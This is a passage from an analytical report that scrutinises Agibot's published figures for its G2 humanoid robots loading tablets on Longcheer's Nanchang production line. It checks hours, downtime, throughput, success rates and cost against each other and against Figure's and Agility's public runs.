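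The first day accounts for a large part of the shortfall. The robots' recorded time was 47 minutes short of the full shift that day, and no more than about 15 minutes short on average over the other five. A late start, battery changes or unreported stoppages could explain the difference, or Agibot may have been timing the broadcast instead of the robots. A daily meal break wouldn't explain it, because it would have shortened every day by a similar amount.

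### The 105 days and the 3,000 hours

紫牛新闻 reports 105 days of stable running. This counts calendar days, including the first and last, so it would include any days the plant was closed. At 11 hours a day, a robot would have worked at most 1,155 hours.

The real figure was probably much lower, at least at first. A robot that started on March 16 could have worked 30 shifts, or 330 hours, by April 14. Yi reports 140 hours, less than half of that. The robot may have joined the line later, worked shorter shifts or spent much of the month under repair.

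Leitech reported that all eight robots ran continuously for the full 105 days, "without glitches". But Agibot had only two robots in the April broadcast and reached eight by May, and engineers fixed dozens of problems during those months. Longcheer did keep the installation on its main line for the 105 days, which a customer would be unlikely to do if the machines constantly held up its workers. IT之家 reported on November 27, 256 days after the March start, that the loading work was still running stably, but did not say how many hours the robots had worked.

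Ai Wen gave 证券时报 a much larger figure on June 24, citing more than 3,000 hours of continuous operation as evidence of the arms' long-term stability. One robot would need 125 days without a pause to reach 3,000 hours. Only 101 days had passed since mid-March, so no single robot could have reached that total on the main line, even running day and night. A robot working 11-hour shifts couldn't have reached it either, even if it had started at the beginning of December.

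The 3,000 hours could come from an endurance test in which one arm repeated its movements day and night, or they could be a total across several robots. Eight G2s on factory hours would reach that total in only 34 days. A long test of one arm can reveal joint wear that appears only after 2,000 hours, which eight robots running for 375 hours each would miss. Testing eight robots is more likely to reveal a defect that affects one robot in eight.

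### Downtime below 4%

AGIBOT first reported a downtime loss below 4% in April, alongside the 140 hours. In July, it gave the same figure alongside the 64 hours from June. The company may have measured downtime again, or it may have reused the April figure. The June hours would be consistent with a loss below 4%, since two missing hours out of 66 are 3%. The first day alone would exceed that limit, because its 47 missing minutes are 7% of the shift.

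Another uncertainty is whether the 4% applies to each robot or to the whole section. If each of eight robots is down for 4% of the time, and their stoppages are independent, the chance that all eight are working at a given moment is:

0.96^8 = 0.72

At least one robot would be out of action more than a quarter of the time. If a section needed all eight robots, each could be down only about 0.5% of the time for the section's total downtime to stay at 4%. The Nanchang section is probably somewhere in between, because a G2 can move to another station and two robots doing the same test can partly cover for each other.

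Downtime also excludes time lost to slow work or waiting. A robot that takes 40 seconds to do a 20-second job still counts as available, and so does one that stands idle because no tablet has arrived. The 4% downtime figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the section kept up with the line.

### The factory's standard and the car industry's

The 4% limit is only slightly stricter than what factories already accept, by Ai Wen's account. He told 证券时报 that factories allow their equipment to be down with faults for 4 to 5% of a day. He put this at up to half an hour for a plant that works 20 hours a day, though 4 to 5% of 20 hours is 48 to 60 minutes.

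Ai said that the car industry would not tolerate this. Half an hour of downtime can include more than a dozen failures, he said, whereas the robots were required to run for a full month without a fault. He seems to have meant the standards for cars, not those for machines in car plants, because he had just compared the robots' software with automotive and self-driving systems. A failure on the road matters a great deal to a driver, even if the car's availability is otherwise excellent.

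A machine can meet either standard and fail the other, because they measure different things. In a month of 30 shifts, or 330 hours, a robot that breaks down once and takes eight hours to repair is down for 2.4% of the time, which meets the factory's standard but not the car industry's. A robot that runs all month without a fault but then needs two full shifts of maintenance has downtime above 6%, so it meets only the car industry's standard.

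Frequent short stops can be worse than a rare long one when people work before and after the robots on the line. The factory can assign workers elsewhere during a planned two-hour repair, but they have to wait through a two-minute stop every half hour. Agibot's stricter target is therefore useful to Longcheer, even if a factory would normally accept less.

### Tablets per hour

The section's pace follows from the tablet counts and the working hours. The April row uses Agibot's task count, on the assumption that a task then meant one tablet at one station:

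| Period | Tablets | Hours | Tablets per hour | One tablet every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April broadcast | 2,283 | 8 | 285 | 12.6 seconds |
| June 23 | 3,086 | 10.2 | 302 | 11.9 seconds |
| June 24 to 28 | 14,539 | about 53.8 | 270 | 13.3 seconds |
| All six days in June | 17,625 | 64 | 275 | 13.1 seconds |
| Advertised maximum | | | 310 | 11.6 seconds |

Output on the first day came within 3% of the advertised maximum, but the six-day average was 11% below it. Most of the slowdown came on the last two days, a Saturday and a Sunday. ITBear科技资讯's count of 12,216 tablets after four days implies about 3,050 a day until then and 2,700 a day over the weekend. The robots may have slowed down, or fewer tablets may have reached them. The totals don't show which happened, because the loading section could handle only as many tablets as the rest of the line sent it.

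Factories plan around the line pace, the interval at which finished units must leave the line to meet its target:

line pace = working time / required output

Neither company has published the target for this line. If it was the 3,000 tablets per shift that AGIBOT reported in April, the required pace over 11 hours was one tablet every 13.2 seconds, almost exactly the June average. This would support 证券时报's first-day report that the robots kept strictly to the factory's pace. However, 3,000 could be what the robots produced rather than a target, in which case the comparison only measures the robots against their own output. Longcheer's hourly output before the robots arrived would be a better benchmark, but the accounts of the run don't include it.

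### Why 310 an hour can't be one robot's ordinary cycle

Agibot gives the cycle time, the time one robot takes for one complete operation, as 18 to 20 seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a robot that handles one tablet at a time can complete at most 200 operations an hour:

3,600 / 18 = 200

3,600 / 20 = 180

A single robot would have to finish one unit every 11.6 seconds to reach 310 an hour, but several outlets report that rate alongside a cycle of 18 to 20 seconds as if the two figures agreed. CnTechPost attributes both to the G2, and Leitech wrongly describes the 18-to-20-second cycle as "translating to" 310 units an hour.

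The simplest explanation is that two robots shared the work. Together they could complete 360 to 400 operations an hour, so 310 would leave some time for waiting. Yi's remark that 310 an hour matched "two human stations" also suggests this. Yi attributes the whole output to the one robot the camera followed, but Agibot had two robots working that day. The April total of 2,283 tasks is also more plausible for two robots. One robot would have had to finish a task every 12.6 seconds for eight hours, while two would have had about 25 seconds per task.

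Alternatively, one robot may have handled two tablets in overlapping cycles. If each tablet took 20 seconds from pickup to return, the robot could load a second cabinet while the first ran its test and finish two tablets every 20 seconds, or 360 an hour. It could also carry a tablet in each hand. At least some of the G2s could work at more than one cabinet, so overlapping cycles are physically plausible, but none of the accounts describes a robot working this way.

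The June figures fit the two-robot explanation better. Eight robots did 64,828 tasks in 64 hours, which is about 127 per robot per hour, or one every 28 seconds. With four tests, the natural arrangement is two robots per test, and each pair would have handled up to about 300 tablets an hour. If a single G2 could load 310 an hour, four robots would have been enough and Longcheer would have had little reason to use eight. AGIBOT's April announcement lists the 310 as the throughput of the whole deployment, which included several G2s.

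If the cycle time is right, the robots were working for 18 to 20 of every 28 seconds and waiting for the rest. They might have been waiting for a tablet, a test to finish or another robot to move out of the way. Downtime of 4% is too little to explain the gap, so the line or the cabinets probably limited the section's output more than the speed of the arms did.

### What "80 to 90% of a person" means

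Ai Wen told 证券时报 that the G2 was roughly level with human workers, at about 80 to 90% of their efficiency. He didn't say what period he meant, or whether he was comparing the robots with experienced staff, new recruits or the plant's official standard for the job. Leitech later listed the figure among the results of the 105 days, but 证券时报 presents it as a rough estimate of the robots' efficiency at the time.

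How the robot compares with a person depends heavily on whether "efficiency" means speed or output per shift. A robot that works at 85% of a person's speed for 11 hours does as much as that person does in 9 hours and 21 minutes. If people at the station spend an hour and 40 minutes of the shift on meals and rest, the two finish about level. If Ai was already comparing whole shifts, the robot is about 15% behind.

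The cycle time gives a rough idea of the human speed he might have meant. If a robot takes 18 to 20 seconds and is 80 to 90% as fast as a person, the person takes about 14 to 18 seconds. Yi's two human stations, at 155 tablets an hour each, had 23 seconds per tablet. These figures can both be right, because a worker who needs only 16 seconds will still spend 23 on each tablet if they arrive 23 seconds apart.

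The estimate is also evidence against one robot loading 310 tablets an hour. If that were 80 to 90% of a person's rate, a person would load 344 to 388 an hour, or roughly one every 10 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with two human stations together loading 310.

A robot can be slower than a person and still keep the line's pace. At 310 tablets an hour, each of two robots sharing a test has 23 seconds per tablet, which is enough for an 18-to-20-second cycle. A faster worker would wait longer for the next tablet. Ai's claims about efficiency and line pace are compatible, provided the station has enough robots.

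A slower robot takes longer to catch up after a stop. If one of the pair stops for two minutes at this pace, about five tablets pile up. A robot that can load 180 to 200 tablets an hour, and must load 155 an hour to keep up, would need 7 to 12 minutes to clear them. A person who can load 200 to 250 an hour would need about 3 to 7 minutes. Several stops close together could leave a robot behind for a long time, even if its average speed looked sufficient.

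Longcheer's Li Long was less satisfied with the robots' speed than Ai was. He told Zhang that robots needed to match the pace of human workers while staying very reliable, and called this "the key problem we still need to solve". The section may have kept up in June, but with only 3 to 5 seconds to spare on each tablet at the advertised maximum, Longcheer couldn't speed up the line by much without faster robots or more of them.

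## What a livestream can prove, and how other public runs compare

Li Long of Longcheer gave a simple reason for the April broadcast. "We wanted people to see it with their own eyes," he told Yi, who also quoted a viewer's comment: "Finally, proof — not a demo." Watching robots work is evidence, but it doesn't support everything Agibot concluded. To get from the June video to the claim that humanoid robots are ready for factory work, a viewer has to accept five things:

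1. The video was live and unedited.
2. The line was doing its normal work.
3. Nobody controlled the robots from a distance.
4. Agibot's counts are right.
5. The six days were typical of how the robots work.

Viewers could check a good deal about the video, a little about the production line, and almost nothing about remote control. They had no way to check whether the week was typical. A patient viewer could have tested one of the counts.

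### An unedited video

Agibot told the press that the stream was unedited and unrehearsed. The best support for this is that the company announced the dates on June 5, 18 days ahead, so it couldn't film for a month and publish the best six days, and stopping early would have been embarrassing. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason.

However, the advance notice committed Agibot to much less than a trial registration would. It contained no target, no definition of a failure and no list of the figures Agibot would publish, so the company could still choose its headline numbers after seeing the results.

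A viewer could look for cuts, such as a tablet that vanishes from the belt or a robot that suddenly changes position. A delay of a few minutes is harder to notice, and it would let a broadcaster switch cameras before viewers saw something go wrong. Viewers also can't see what happens outside the frame. In April, according to Yi, the camera followed a single robot, although at least one more was working. Time-stamped original recordings from fixed cameras at every station would resolve these doubts.

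Selection before the broadcast is probably a more serious concern than editing. Agibot let its published success rate fall after the door fault, which doesn't fit well with hiding problems. But a company whose robots jam in rehearsal won't invite an audience, and Agibot went live only after more than 100 days of repairs on the main line. The public therefore sees successful runs more often than it would if factory runs were picked at random. This doesn't make the Nanchang results false, but it weakens any conclusion about humanoid robots in general.

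### Normal production

Viewers could see a moving belt, tablets and people at work, but not whether Longcheer had slowed the line, limited it to one easy tablet model or stationed extra engineers off camera. AGIBOT (2026) wrote in its June 29 announcement that "production lines do not pause for robots." However, neither company has published the line's pace in other weeks for comparison.

At least two journalists reported from the plant, one from National Business Daily on the opening day and one from Jiefang Daily on June 24. Both described people working on the same line, which supports Agibot's account. A visitor can also notice things the cameras miss, and the Jiefang Daily article in 上观新闻 is the fullest source on the stacked tablets and the person who separated them. But a day's visit is too short to verify a six-day total, and the article doesn't include the number of engineers standing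 by.

Longcheer very likely has the records to show whether the livestream captured normal production. A manufacturing execution system like the plant's normally stores each device's serial number and the time and result of every test. Longcheer could compare tablets per hour, models on the line and people on shift during the broadcast week with the figures for the weeks before it. If they matched, there would be little reason to doubt that the week was normal.

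### No remote control

Video is poor evidence of whether a robot is working on its own, because an arm steered by a person in another room can look just like one run by its own software. A pause before a correction could mean that someone has taken over or that the robot is trying again. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* describes similar doubts about a May 2026 broadcast by the American robot maker Figure.

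In April, AGIBOT described the robots as picking up tablets "autonomously", but it did not use the word in its June 29 announcement. Constant remote control of eight robots is unlikely for practical reasons, but viewers could not rule out occasional help.

An auditor could check the robots' logs to see whether each command came from the robot's own software or from a person. A simpler test would be to cut the factory's outside connection while keeping the local link between robots and cabinets. An hour would be too short, because the section handled about 1,000 tasks an hour. If the robots needed help once in every 1,000 tasks, they would have a 36% chance of needing none in that hour. Over a full shift of nearly 11,000 tasks, the chance would be about one in 50,000. The auditor would also have to check that nobody inside the building was steering the robots over the local network.

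### Correct counts

Agibot supplied all the June totals. The journalists passed them on, and no source describes anyone else counting.

If the cameras showed all eight robots, an outsider with the recordings could check the larger total by sampling. Thirty ten-minute stretches picked at random should contain about 5,000 tasks in all if Agibot's total is right. A count of 4,000 would be a clear sign that the total is too high.

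The same sample would be almost useless for checking the 99.99% success rate. At that rate, 5,000 tasks should include about half a failure on average, so seeing none would mean very little. It would be much better at detecting frequent human help. The sample covers about 8% of the working time, which gives these chances of catching at least one intervention, provided it happened in view of a camera:

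| Interventions over the six days | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 65 (one per 1,000 tasks) | more than 99% |

Longcheer's test records would be a better check, since each of the 17,625 tablets should appear in them. The company might reasonably object that production volumes and defect rates are its clients' secrets. An outside auditor could examine the raw records in confidence and publish only the totals.

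The auditor would also need a protocol, published before the run, that defined what counted as a task, a retry, a failure and an intervention. Without one, an auditor could check Agibot's arithmetic but not whether the 99.99% figure meant what a reader would expect.

### Six typical days

Everyone at the plant knew the dates in advance. Agibot could service the robots beforehand and have its best engineers ready, and Longcheer could avoid scheduling a difficult product that week. None of this would be dishonest, but it could make the robots perform better than in an average week. Yao Maoqing of Agibot said the robots had done the same work every day since March, and the company reported in November that they were still doing it, but neither statement included daily results.

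Results for the month before and the month after the livestream would answer most of these questions. Surprise visits would help too, because nobody could prepare for them.

If the stacked tablets were the only time a person had to step in, the broadcast is strong evidence that the robots don't need human help several times a day. Agibot hasn't published a count of interventions, though, so that condition is unconfirmed.

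Even a viewer who accepts all five premises can draw a conclusion about only one job in one factory. The robots' humanlike appearance may tempt people to conclude more. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, warned that a humanoid doing a dance move triggers more misleading assumptions than a robot arm doing the same move. The same could easily happen when people watch a humanoid handle tablets. They know that a worker who can load a test cabinet can also sweep the floor, and they may assume the same of a machine with a head and two arms.

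### Longcheer as investor and customer

Longcheer isn't an independent source for Agibot's figures, though it is the obvious party to confirm them. It joined Agibot's March 2025 funding round, which Tencent led, according to *Former Huawei "Genius Youth" Secures Tencent-Backed Funding for Agibot Robotics* (Zhang, 2025), an article for the Chinese business site TMTPOST. The article doesn't give the size of Longcheer's stake, but it says Tencent ended up with 2.06% of the company and another participant, the motor maker Wolong Electric Drive, with 0.76%.

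If Longcheer had bought as small a stake as Wolong did, its shares would be worth about RMB 450 million at Agibot's valuation in early December 2026, ignoring any dilution from later rounds. That is about an eighth of Longcheer's gross profit for 2025, and far more than eight robots could save in wages. On those assumptions, Longcheer would gain more from a rise in Agibot's value than from the robots' work on this line. It also wants to build its own robotics business, so a successful broadcast would be good publicity for both companies.

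But Longcheer also has a strong interest in a working line. It makes tablets for demanding clients at a thin margin, and dozens of its employees have to wait when the robots stop. It might praise a bad robot in public, but it would be unlikely to keep one on its main line for months.

Li Long's remarks don't sound like pure promotion either. He talked openly about collisions and lost commands, and said speed was still a problem. In April, he told Yi that, for now, embodied AI works in "synergy" with traditional robot arms rather than replacing them. An investor who only wanted to raise Agibot's value would have had little reason to say that.

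Longcheer's decision to keep the robots and give them a second job in November is therefore better evidence than its praise. But the price isn't public, and keeping the robots is a much weaker endorsement if Agibot provided them at a steep discount than if Longcheer paid full price.

### The UN-backed award

In late November 2026, Agibot received the "Deployable Solution Award" in Vienna for the G2's loading and unloading work. Song (2026), in *智元精灵G2产线方案获联合国工发组织“可部署解决方案奖”*, reported the award for Shanghai Securities News, using information from Agibot. The award was part of a global call for sustainable industrial AI projects, which the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) launched with four other UN bodies and the World Robot Cooperation Organization.

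UNIDO, the other organizers and outside technical experts judged the entries together. The category is for projects that are ready for a pilot in a new region, and Eastmoney's *智元精灵G2产线方案斩获联合国工发组织“可部署解决方案奖* (2026) adds that they should be "mature". The call also had a category for less developed work, the "Emerging Solution Award". Huawei Digital Power's *Die Yalong River Hydropower Development Company, Ltd. und Huawei gewinnen gemeinsam* (2026) announces that award for an AI system that Huawei developed with a hydropower company.

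The reports don't include the scoring criteria. A 2025 call by several of the same UN bodies gives some idea of how such a contest works, although it was about the inclusive digital economy. According to UNIDO and UNCTAD's *UNIDO, UNCTAD, UNDCO, ODET, and partners launch global call* (2025), the jury was to score submissions on how well they fit UN development goals, how easily others could copy and expand them, how inclusive they were, and their real-world impact. The jury had just over three weeks to review five subject tracks. The call didn't mention factory visits, tests or checks of company data.

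If the 2026 judges worked in a similar way, they read Agibot's description of the installation and found it credible and worth repeating elsewhere. Some of them were technical experts, which gives their opinion some weight. But nothing in the reports suggests that they examined the June logs, counted failures or measured how much help the robots needed. The award is therefore modest evidence that the installation exists and could be copied, but almost no evidence that the success rate was 99.99%. It was given for being ready to pilot, so it is weak support for the view, which Song reports from within the industry, that it is authoritative UN recognition of embodied AI's industrial use.

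### Six versions of the April result

Published figures can also change as they pass from one text to another, and sometimes they change at the source. The announcement of the Longcheer installation on Agibot's own website, dated April 14, gives a success rate of "over 99%". The version that AGIBOT distributed through a newswire the next day has "over 99.9%". Most of the other figures are identical in the two versions, including output per hour, cycle time and downtime. News reports of the April 14 broadcast added several more variants:

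| Source | Robots in the broadcast | Success rate | Most failures this allows in 2,283 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT, own website | not given | over 99% | 22 |
| AGIBOT, newswire | not given | over 99.9% | 2 |
| Yi | 1 | above 99.5% | 11 |
| Our Today | 4 | over 99.9% | 2 |
| CnTechPost | 1 | zero errors | 0 |
| 上观新闻 | 2 | 100% | 0 |

These rates don't strictly contradict each other, since a perfect day is also a day above 99%. The two versions of the announcement may also refer to the robots' whole time on the line rather than the broadcast. But the extra nine allows only a tenth as many failures, and Agibot hasn't explained it. The company could have corrected a typo or decided to make a stronger claim.

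Yi reported "no major failure", which allows for small problems, while other outlets reported no errors at all. Perhaps the robots made a few mistakes that they or a worker quickly fixed, and some accounts left them out.

Reports also differ on other details from April. Yi put the audience in the tens of thousands, while 上观新闻 later put it at more than 200,000. Yi reported that the robot needs as little as 15 minutes to calibrate itself to a new scene, and Our Today gave five.

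Most of these changes make the robots look better, as did the reports of round-the-clock work in June, so the earliest and most detailed version of a figure is the safer one to use. This rule helps less with the two April announcements, which the same company made a day apart.

### Other public runs

Agibot's first factory broadcast took place in July 2025 at a car-parts plant in Mianyang, in southwestern China. A2-W robots, an earlier wheeled model with two arms, had been there for about a month. They had to find bins, plan their own routes and carry the bins to the right shelves, according to Xinhua's *Chinese humanoid robots demonstrate industrial capabilities in live factory test*. In three hours, they completed two "full logistics shifts" of about 90 minutes each and moved over 1,600 boxes, more than 800 per shift.

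The plant's owner, Fulin P.M., then ordered nearly 100 robots for tens of millions of yuan. A Jiefang Daily article about the deal, carried by the Shanghai Municipal Government, reports "almost zero errors" in one paragraph and a "flawless performance" in the next.

Figure's broadcast is the best-known rival to the June run. It began in May 2026 as an eight-hour test at the company's headquarters in San Jose, California. Figure's two-legged robots picked up packages, found the barcodes and placed each package barcode-down on a conveyor. Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure* traces the idea to a challenge from Scott Walter, an industrial automation specialist. Figure kept the stream going for 200 hours, and the robots handled nearly 250,000 packages, about one every three seconds.

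After the first day, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported more than 30,000 packages and "zero failures". Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* also reports an expert's observation that some barcodes faced the wrong way and that a robot had knocked a package off. By the end of the 200 hours, the claim was of no *hardware* failures. A package left with its barcode facing up is a sorting error, but it can happen without a hardware failure.

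Longer deployments get less attention because nobody broadcasts them. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two of Figure's older robots loaded parts in the body shop during an 11-month project that ended in 2025. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded and 1,250 hours of running time, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Eleven months of such shifts total about 2,400 hours, so the robots ran for roughly half of the available time, or a quarter if the 1,250 hours are the two robots' combined total. Part of the gap is due to Figure testing the robots at the plant before full deployment.

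Agility Robotics has the other long record. In November 2025, the company announced that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse bins) for the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit had been working there commercially since 2024.

| Run | Hours | Robots | Work done | Site | Failures reported | Human interventions | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
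| Agibot, Mianyang, July 2025 | 3 | a team | over 1,600 boxes moved | customer's factory | almost none | not reported | apparently Agibot |
| Agibot, Nanchang, April 2026 | 8 | probably 2 | 2,283 tasks | customer's factory | none in most accounts | not reported | Agibot |
| Figure, San Jose, May 2026 | 200 | at least 3, in turns | nearly 250,000 packages | Figure's headquarters | no hardware failures | described as unsupervised | Figure |
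| Agibot, Nanchang, June 2026 | 64 | 8 | 64,828 tasks | customer's factory | 0.01% | at least 1 | Agibot |
| Figure at BMW, to 2025 | over 1,250 | 2 | over 90,000 parts loaded | customer's factory | not in the headline results | not in the headline results | Figure |
| Agility at GXO, to November 2025 | not given with the total | not given with the total | over 100,000 totes moved | customer's warehouse | not given with the total | not given with the total | Agility |

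As far as the coverage shows, the robot's maker supplied the numbers in every row, so Agibot's June figures are no less independent than the others. They are slightly more informative than most because they include a nonzero failure rate.

### Which comparisons are fair

The April and June runs in Nanchang are the easiest to compare because both used the same robot model in the same factory for the same kind of work. The June run had 28 times as many tasks and covered the whole inspection section. Each robot did about 127 tasks an hour in June, compared with 143 in April if two robots shared the work. The June run is much better evidence of reliability, even though April's success rate looks higher.

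The June run is harder to compare with Figure's broadcast. 上观新闻 quotes a Turkish technology blogger, Esen Karatekin, who argued that Figure's 200 hours took place in a controlled setting, whereas Agibot chose the more difficult test of a real production line. He is right about the setting. Figure ran its broadcast at its headquarters, where it controlled the packages, the conveyor and the pace, and no customer was waiting for the output. A dropped package was embarrassing for Figure, but a stalled robot in Nanchang could hold up a client's tablets and the people working on them.

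The real production line also made some things easier. Tablets of one model are all alike, and each fits a fixture made for it, while packages vary in shape and size and may arrive with the barcode on any side. Figure's robots had to recognize and grasp more varied objects, while Agibot's needed more accurate placement and dependable communication with other machines. Object totals therefore can't show which company has the more capable robot. Figure's robots at headquarters would have passed Digit's 100,000 totes after about 80 hours, but that doesn't make those hours worth more than Digit's year in a customer's warehouse.

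Figure's stream ran day and night for more than eight days, which Agibot's June run didn't attempt, so it is better evidence that a robot station can operate without a nightly pause. But Agibot's run probably included more hours of robot work in which something could go wrong. TechRadar reports that three of Figure's robots took shifts during the first eight hours. If one robot worked at a time throughout, the 200-hour broadcast contained 200 hours of robot work, compared with 512 for Agibot's eight G2s working for 64 hours.

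Ranking the two runs by failures would be unfair to Agibot because the companies counted failures differently. Figure reported zero hardware failures, but it couldn't have reported zero if it had counted every misplaced object. Agibot's success rate fell to 99.99% because of a communication fault in which the robot's arm worked correctly, so Agibot might also have reported zero by Figure's standard.

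Figure's work at BMW is a closer match for Nanchang, because in both cases robots loaded parts at a customer's plant and other people's work depended on them. The BMW project lasted 11 months, but its total of 90,000 parts is only about 40% higher than Agibot's 64,828 tasks. Most of the difference in output rate comes from the number of robots and their pace. The robots at BMW loaded about 72 parts per hour of running time. A car body moves through a plant much more slowly than a tablet does, so the difference doesn't show that the G2 is the better machine. The BMW project is stronger evidence of endurance than the six-day broadcast alone. Longcheer's installation has probably passed the BMW project's running hours since the broadcast, but the companies haven't published a total.

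BMW has also called the deployment successful, in a press release by Torka, and a BMW vice president, Ulrich Wieland, described it as a pilot that the plant had "successfully completed". Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that he plans to use Figure's next model for sorting parts in logistics. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) likewise calls the project a pilot, despite its 1,250 hours. By that usage, Agibot's six-day run in Nanchang would hardly count as more than a pilot, whatever the title of its announcement suggests.

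The Mianyang broadcast isn't a fair comparison with the June run on reliability, because it lasted three hours and used a different robot, which drove around a factory, where the main risks are getting lost or hitting something. The order that followed is more useful evidence than the broadcast's error rate. Fulin had watched the robots in its own plant for about a month before the broadcast, then agreed to buy nearly 100 of them. A purchase can be a mistake, and an order doesn't mean that 100 robots are working, but a customer spending tens of millions of yuan has a much stronger reason to look closely than someone watching a stream.

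## Cost, jobs and the spread to other factories

In commercial terms, a factory has deployed a robot when it keeps using the machine and pays for it because the work is worth the cost. Under this definition, a robot can run well for months without being deployed, for instance if its maker lends it out cheaply to collect data.

Longcheer has kept using the G2s, which have been in its Nanchang plant since December 2025. It also seems to be paying for them. 证券时报 reported on June 29, in an account of a factory visit, that Longcheer had signed a framework order worth several hundred million yuan for nearly 1,000 robots. But a framework order usually sets the terms for later purchases, so this one doesn't show that Longcheer has paid for all of those robots, or how much it paid for the first eight.

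There is much less evidence that the robots are worth their cost. Longcheer could want them for other reasons, since it owns shares in Agibot and sells equipment for collecting robot training data. That equipment brought in no more than 1% of Longcheer's revenue through October, according to 第一财经's *龙旗科技：具身机器人数采设备已量产交付 收入占比不超1%* (2026).

Orders from Agibot's partners also call for some caution. 钛媒体's *智元冲刺港股IPO，备战具身智能淘汰赛*, a critical analysis from August 2026, cites a report in the magazine Caijing that some of Agibot's investors and business partners buy robots in exchange for cooperation or orders, though it doesn't name Longcheer among them. It also quotes Cao Wei of the venture capital firm 蓝驰创投, who says investors now look for large-scale delivery and repeat purchases instead of laboratory demos. A large second order from Longcheer, at a published price, would be much better evidence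 than the first.

### What a G2 costs and what it saves

Ai Wen, the Agibot project director, said a G2 costs about as much as two years of labor. Ordinary line workers at Longcheer earn 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, according to 证券时报, or 72,000 to 84,000 yuan a year, plus social insurance and allowances. A full yearly cost of about 100,000 yuan per worker seems reasonable, which would put the robot at about 200,000 yuan.

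That is at the low end of the "several hundred thousand yuan" that 证券时报 gives as the price. The framework order implies a somewhat higher price. If "several hundred million" means 300 million yuan, each of the 1,000 robots would cost about 300,000 yuan, possibly including software and support.

Leitech's figures are much less favorable. It reports that a humanoid replacing two workers in an electronics plant saves about 140,000 yuan a year in labor but costs 180,000 in depreciation and maintenance, for a net loss of about 40,000 yuan a year. Leitech doesn't give a source for these figures or say which robot they apply to.

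These figures are hard to reconcile with Ai's. Leitech's savings work out at 70,000 yuan a year per worker, so two years of one worker's labor would cost 140,000 yuan. A machine at that price can't plausibly cost 180,000 yuan a year in depreciation and maintenance. Even if Ai meant two years of labor for both workers, the price would be only 280,000 yuan, and the machine would have to lose all its value in about 19 months for depreciation alone to reach 180,000 yuan a year.

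Leitech was probably assuming a more expensive robot. If the robot lasts five years and yearly maintenance costs 10% of its price, a yearly cost of 180,000 yuan implies a price of 600,000 yuan. If it lasts only three years, the implied price is about 415,000 yuan.

Leitech's workers also cost less than Longcheer's. At 100,000 yuan a year per worker, replacing two would save 200,000 yuan, and the robot would make a profit of 20,000 yuan instead of a loss.

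Ai's remark is also ambiguous. He used the word 成本 ("cost") and went on to say that profit margins would widen as the cost of the machine fell, so he may have meant what Agibot spends to build a G2, not what a customer pays. He also told 证券时报 that real-world data currently matter more to Agibot than profit. If the company sells at or near cost for that reason, today's price is a poor guide to what a factory would pay once Agibot needs to make money from the robots.

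### How many workers one robot replaces

The saving depends as much on the number of workers replaced as on the price. Yang Shukai, who manages this kind of deployment at Agibot, told 证券时报 that eight robots can now fully replace the eight workers the inspection section used to have, and that the robots can work both day and night shifts.

It is unclear from his statement whether the eight workers were all on one shift or split across two. If all eight worked at the same time, each robot replaces one person per shift, or two people in total if the line also runs at night. If four worked by day and four by night, each robot replaces half a person per shift.

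According to the article, a worker took about 9 seconds per tablet while looking after seven test machines, whereas the robot the reporter watched was exchanging data with four. At those ratios, eight robots would cover 32 machines, four workers would cover 28, and eight workers would cover 56. These figures suggest that eight robots match about four workers rather than eight, though the number of machines per worker may have differed from one test to another.

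The speed of the arms doesn't seem to limit output. Zhang Long, the deputy head of Longcheer's robotics business, said that the robot handles two tablets in a cycle of 18 to 22 seconds, or 9 to 11 seconds each. The customer requires one tablet every 11.25 seconds, or 320 an hour. Zhang's account makes it more likely that Agibot's advertised 310 tablets an hour came from one robot working in overlapping cycles than from two robots sharing the job.

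Running the robots at night saves money only if there is work for them. In June, they handled the line's output of about 3,000 tablets a day between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. 钛媒体 reports that during the busiest period, all eight robots worked 22 hours a day for half a month. In an ordinary week, though, the line stops at 7 p.m., so a robot there can't replace a night worker unless the factory moves it to another line.

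### When the robot pays for itself

A payback period is the time it takes for savings to cover the purchase price:

payback in years = price / (yearly labor savings − yearly running costs)

The table assumes that a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year and that maintenance costs 10% of the robot's price. The number of workers is the total over all shifts, so "two" could mean one on the day shift and one on the night shift. The last column gives the number of workers a robot must replace to cover its full cost over a five-year life.

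| Price of robot | Payback if it replaces half a worker | One worker | Two workers | Workers needed to break even in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 yuan | 6.7 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 |
| 400,000 yuan | 40 years | 6.7 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 |
| 600,000 yuan | never | 15 years | 4.3 years | 1.8 |

At the price Ai's remark suggests, the robot is a good investment if it replaces one worker but a bad one if it replaces only half a worker. It would replace half a worker if it ran a single shift and the original eight workers were split between day and night. At 600,000 yuan, it has to replace nearly two people. The break-even price for replacing one worker is about 333,000 yuan, close to the rough figure from the framework order, so the Nanchang installation could be either a good or a bad investment.

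Leitech says the humanoid has a longer payback period than an industrial arm, although its own numbers show a yearly loss. Both can be true because the yearly loss includes depreciation, which spreads out the purchase price and isn't a further payment. If a robot costs 600,000 yuan to buy and 60,000 a year to maintain, savings of 140,000 a year leave 80,000 a year to pay back the price. That takes seven and a half years, so a robot with a five-year life would wear out before paying for itself.

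Supervision could lengthen the payback period. If one engineer who costs 200,000 yuan a year looks after the eight robots, each robot costs another 25,000 yuan a year to run. A 200,000-yuan robot that replaces one worker would then take 3.6 years to pay back instead of 2.5. Gasgoo pointed out in November that the public materials don't give the number of engineers behind the robots or the recovery time after a fault. Workers also still change the robots' batteries, which Yang said they do during the lunch break.

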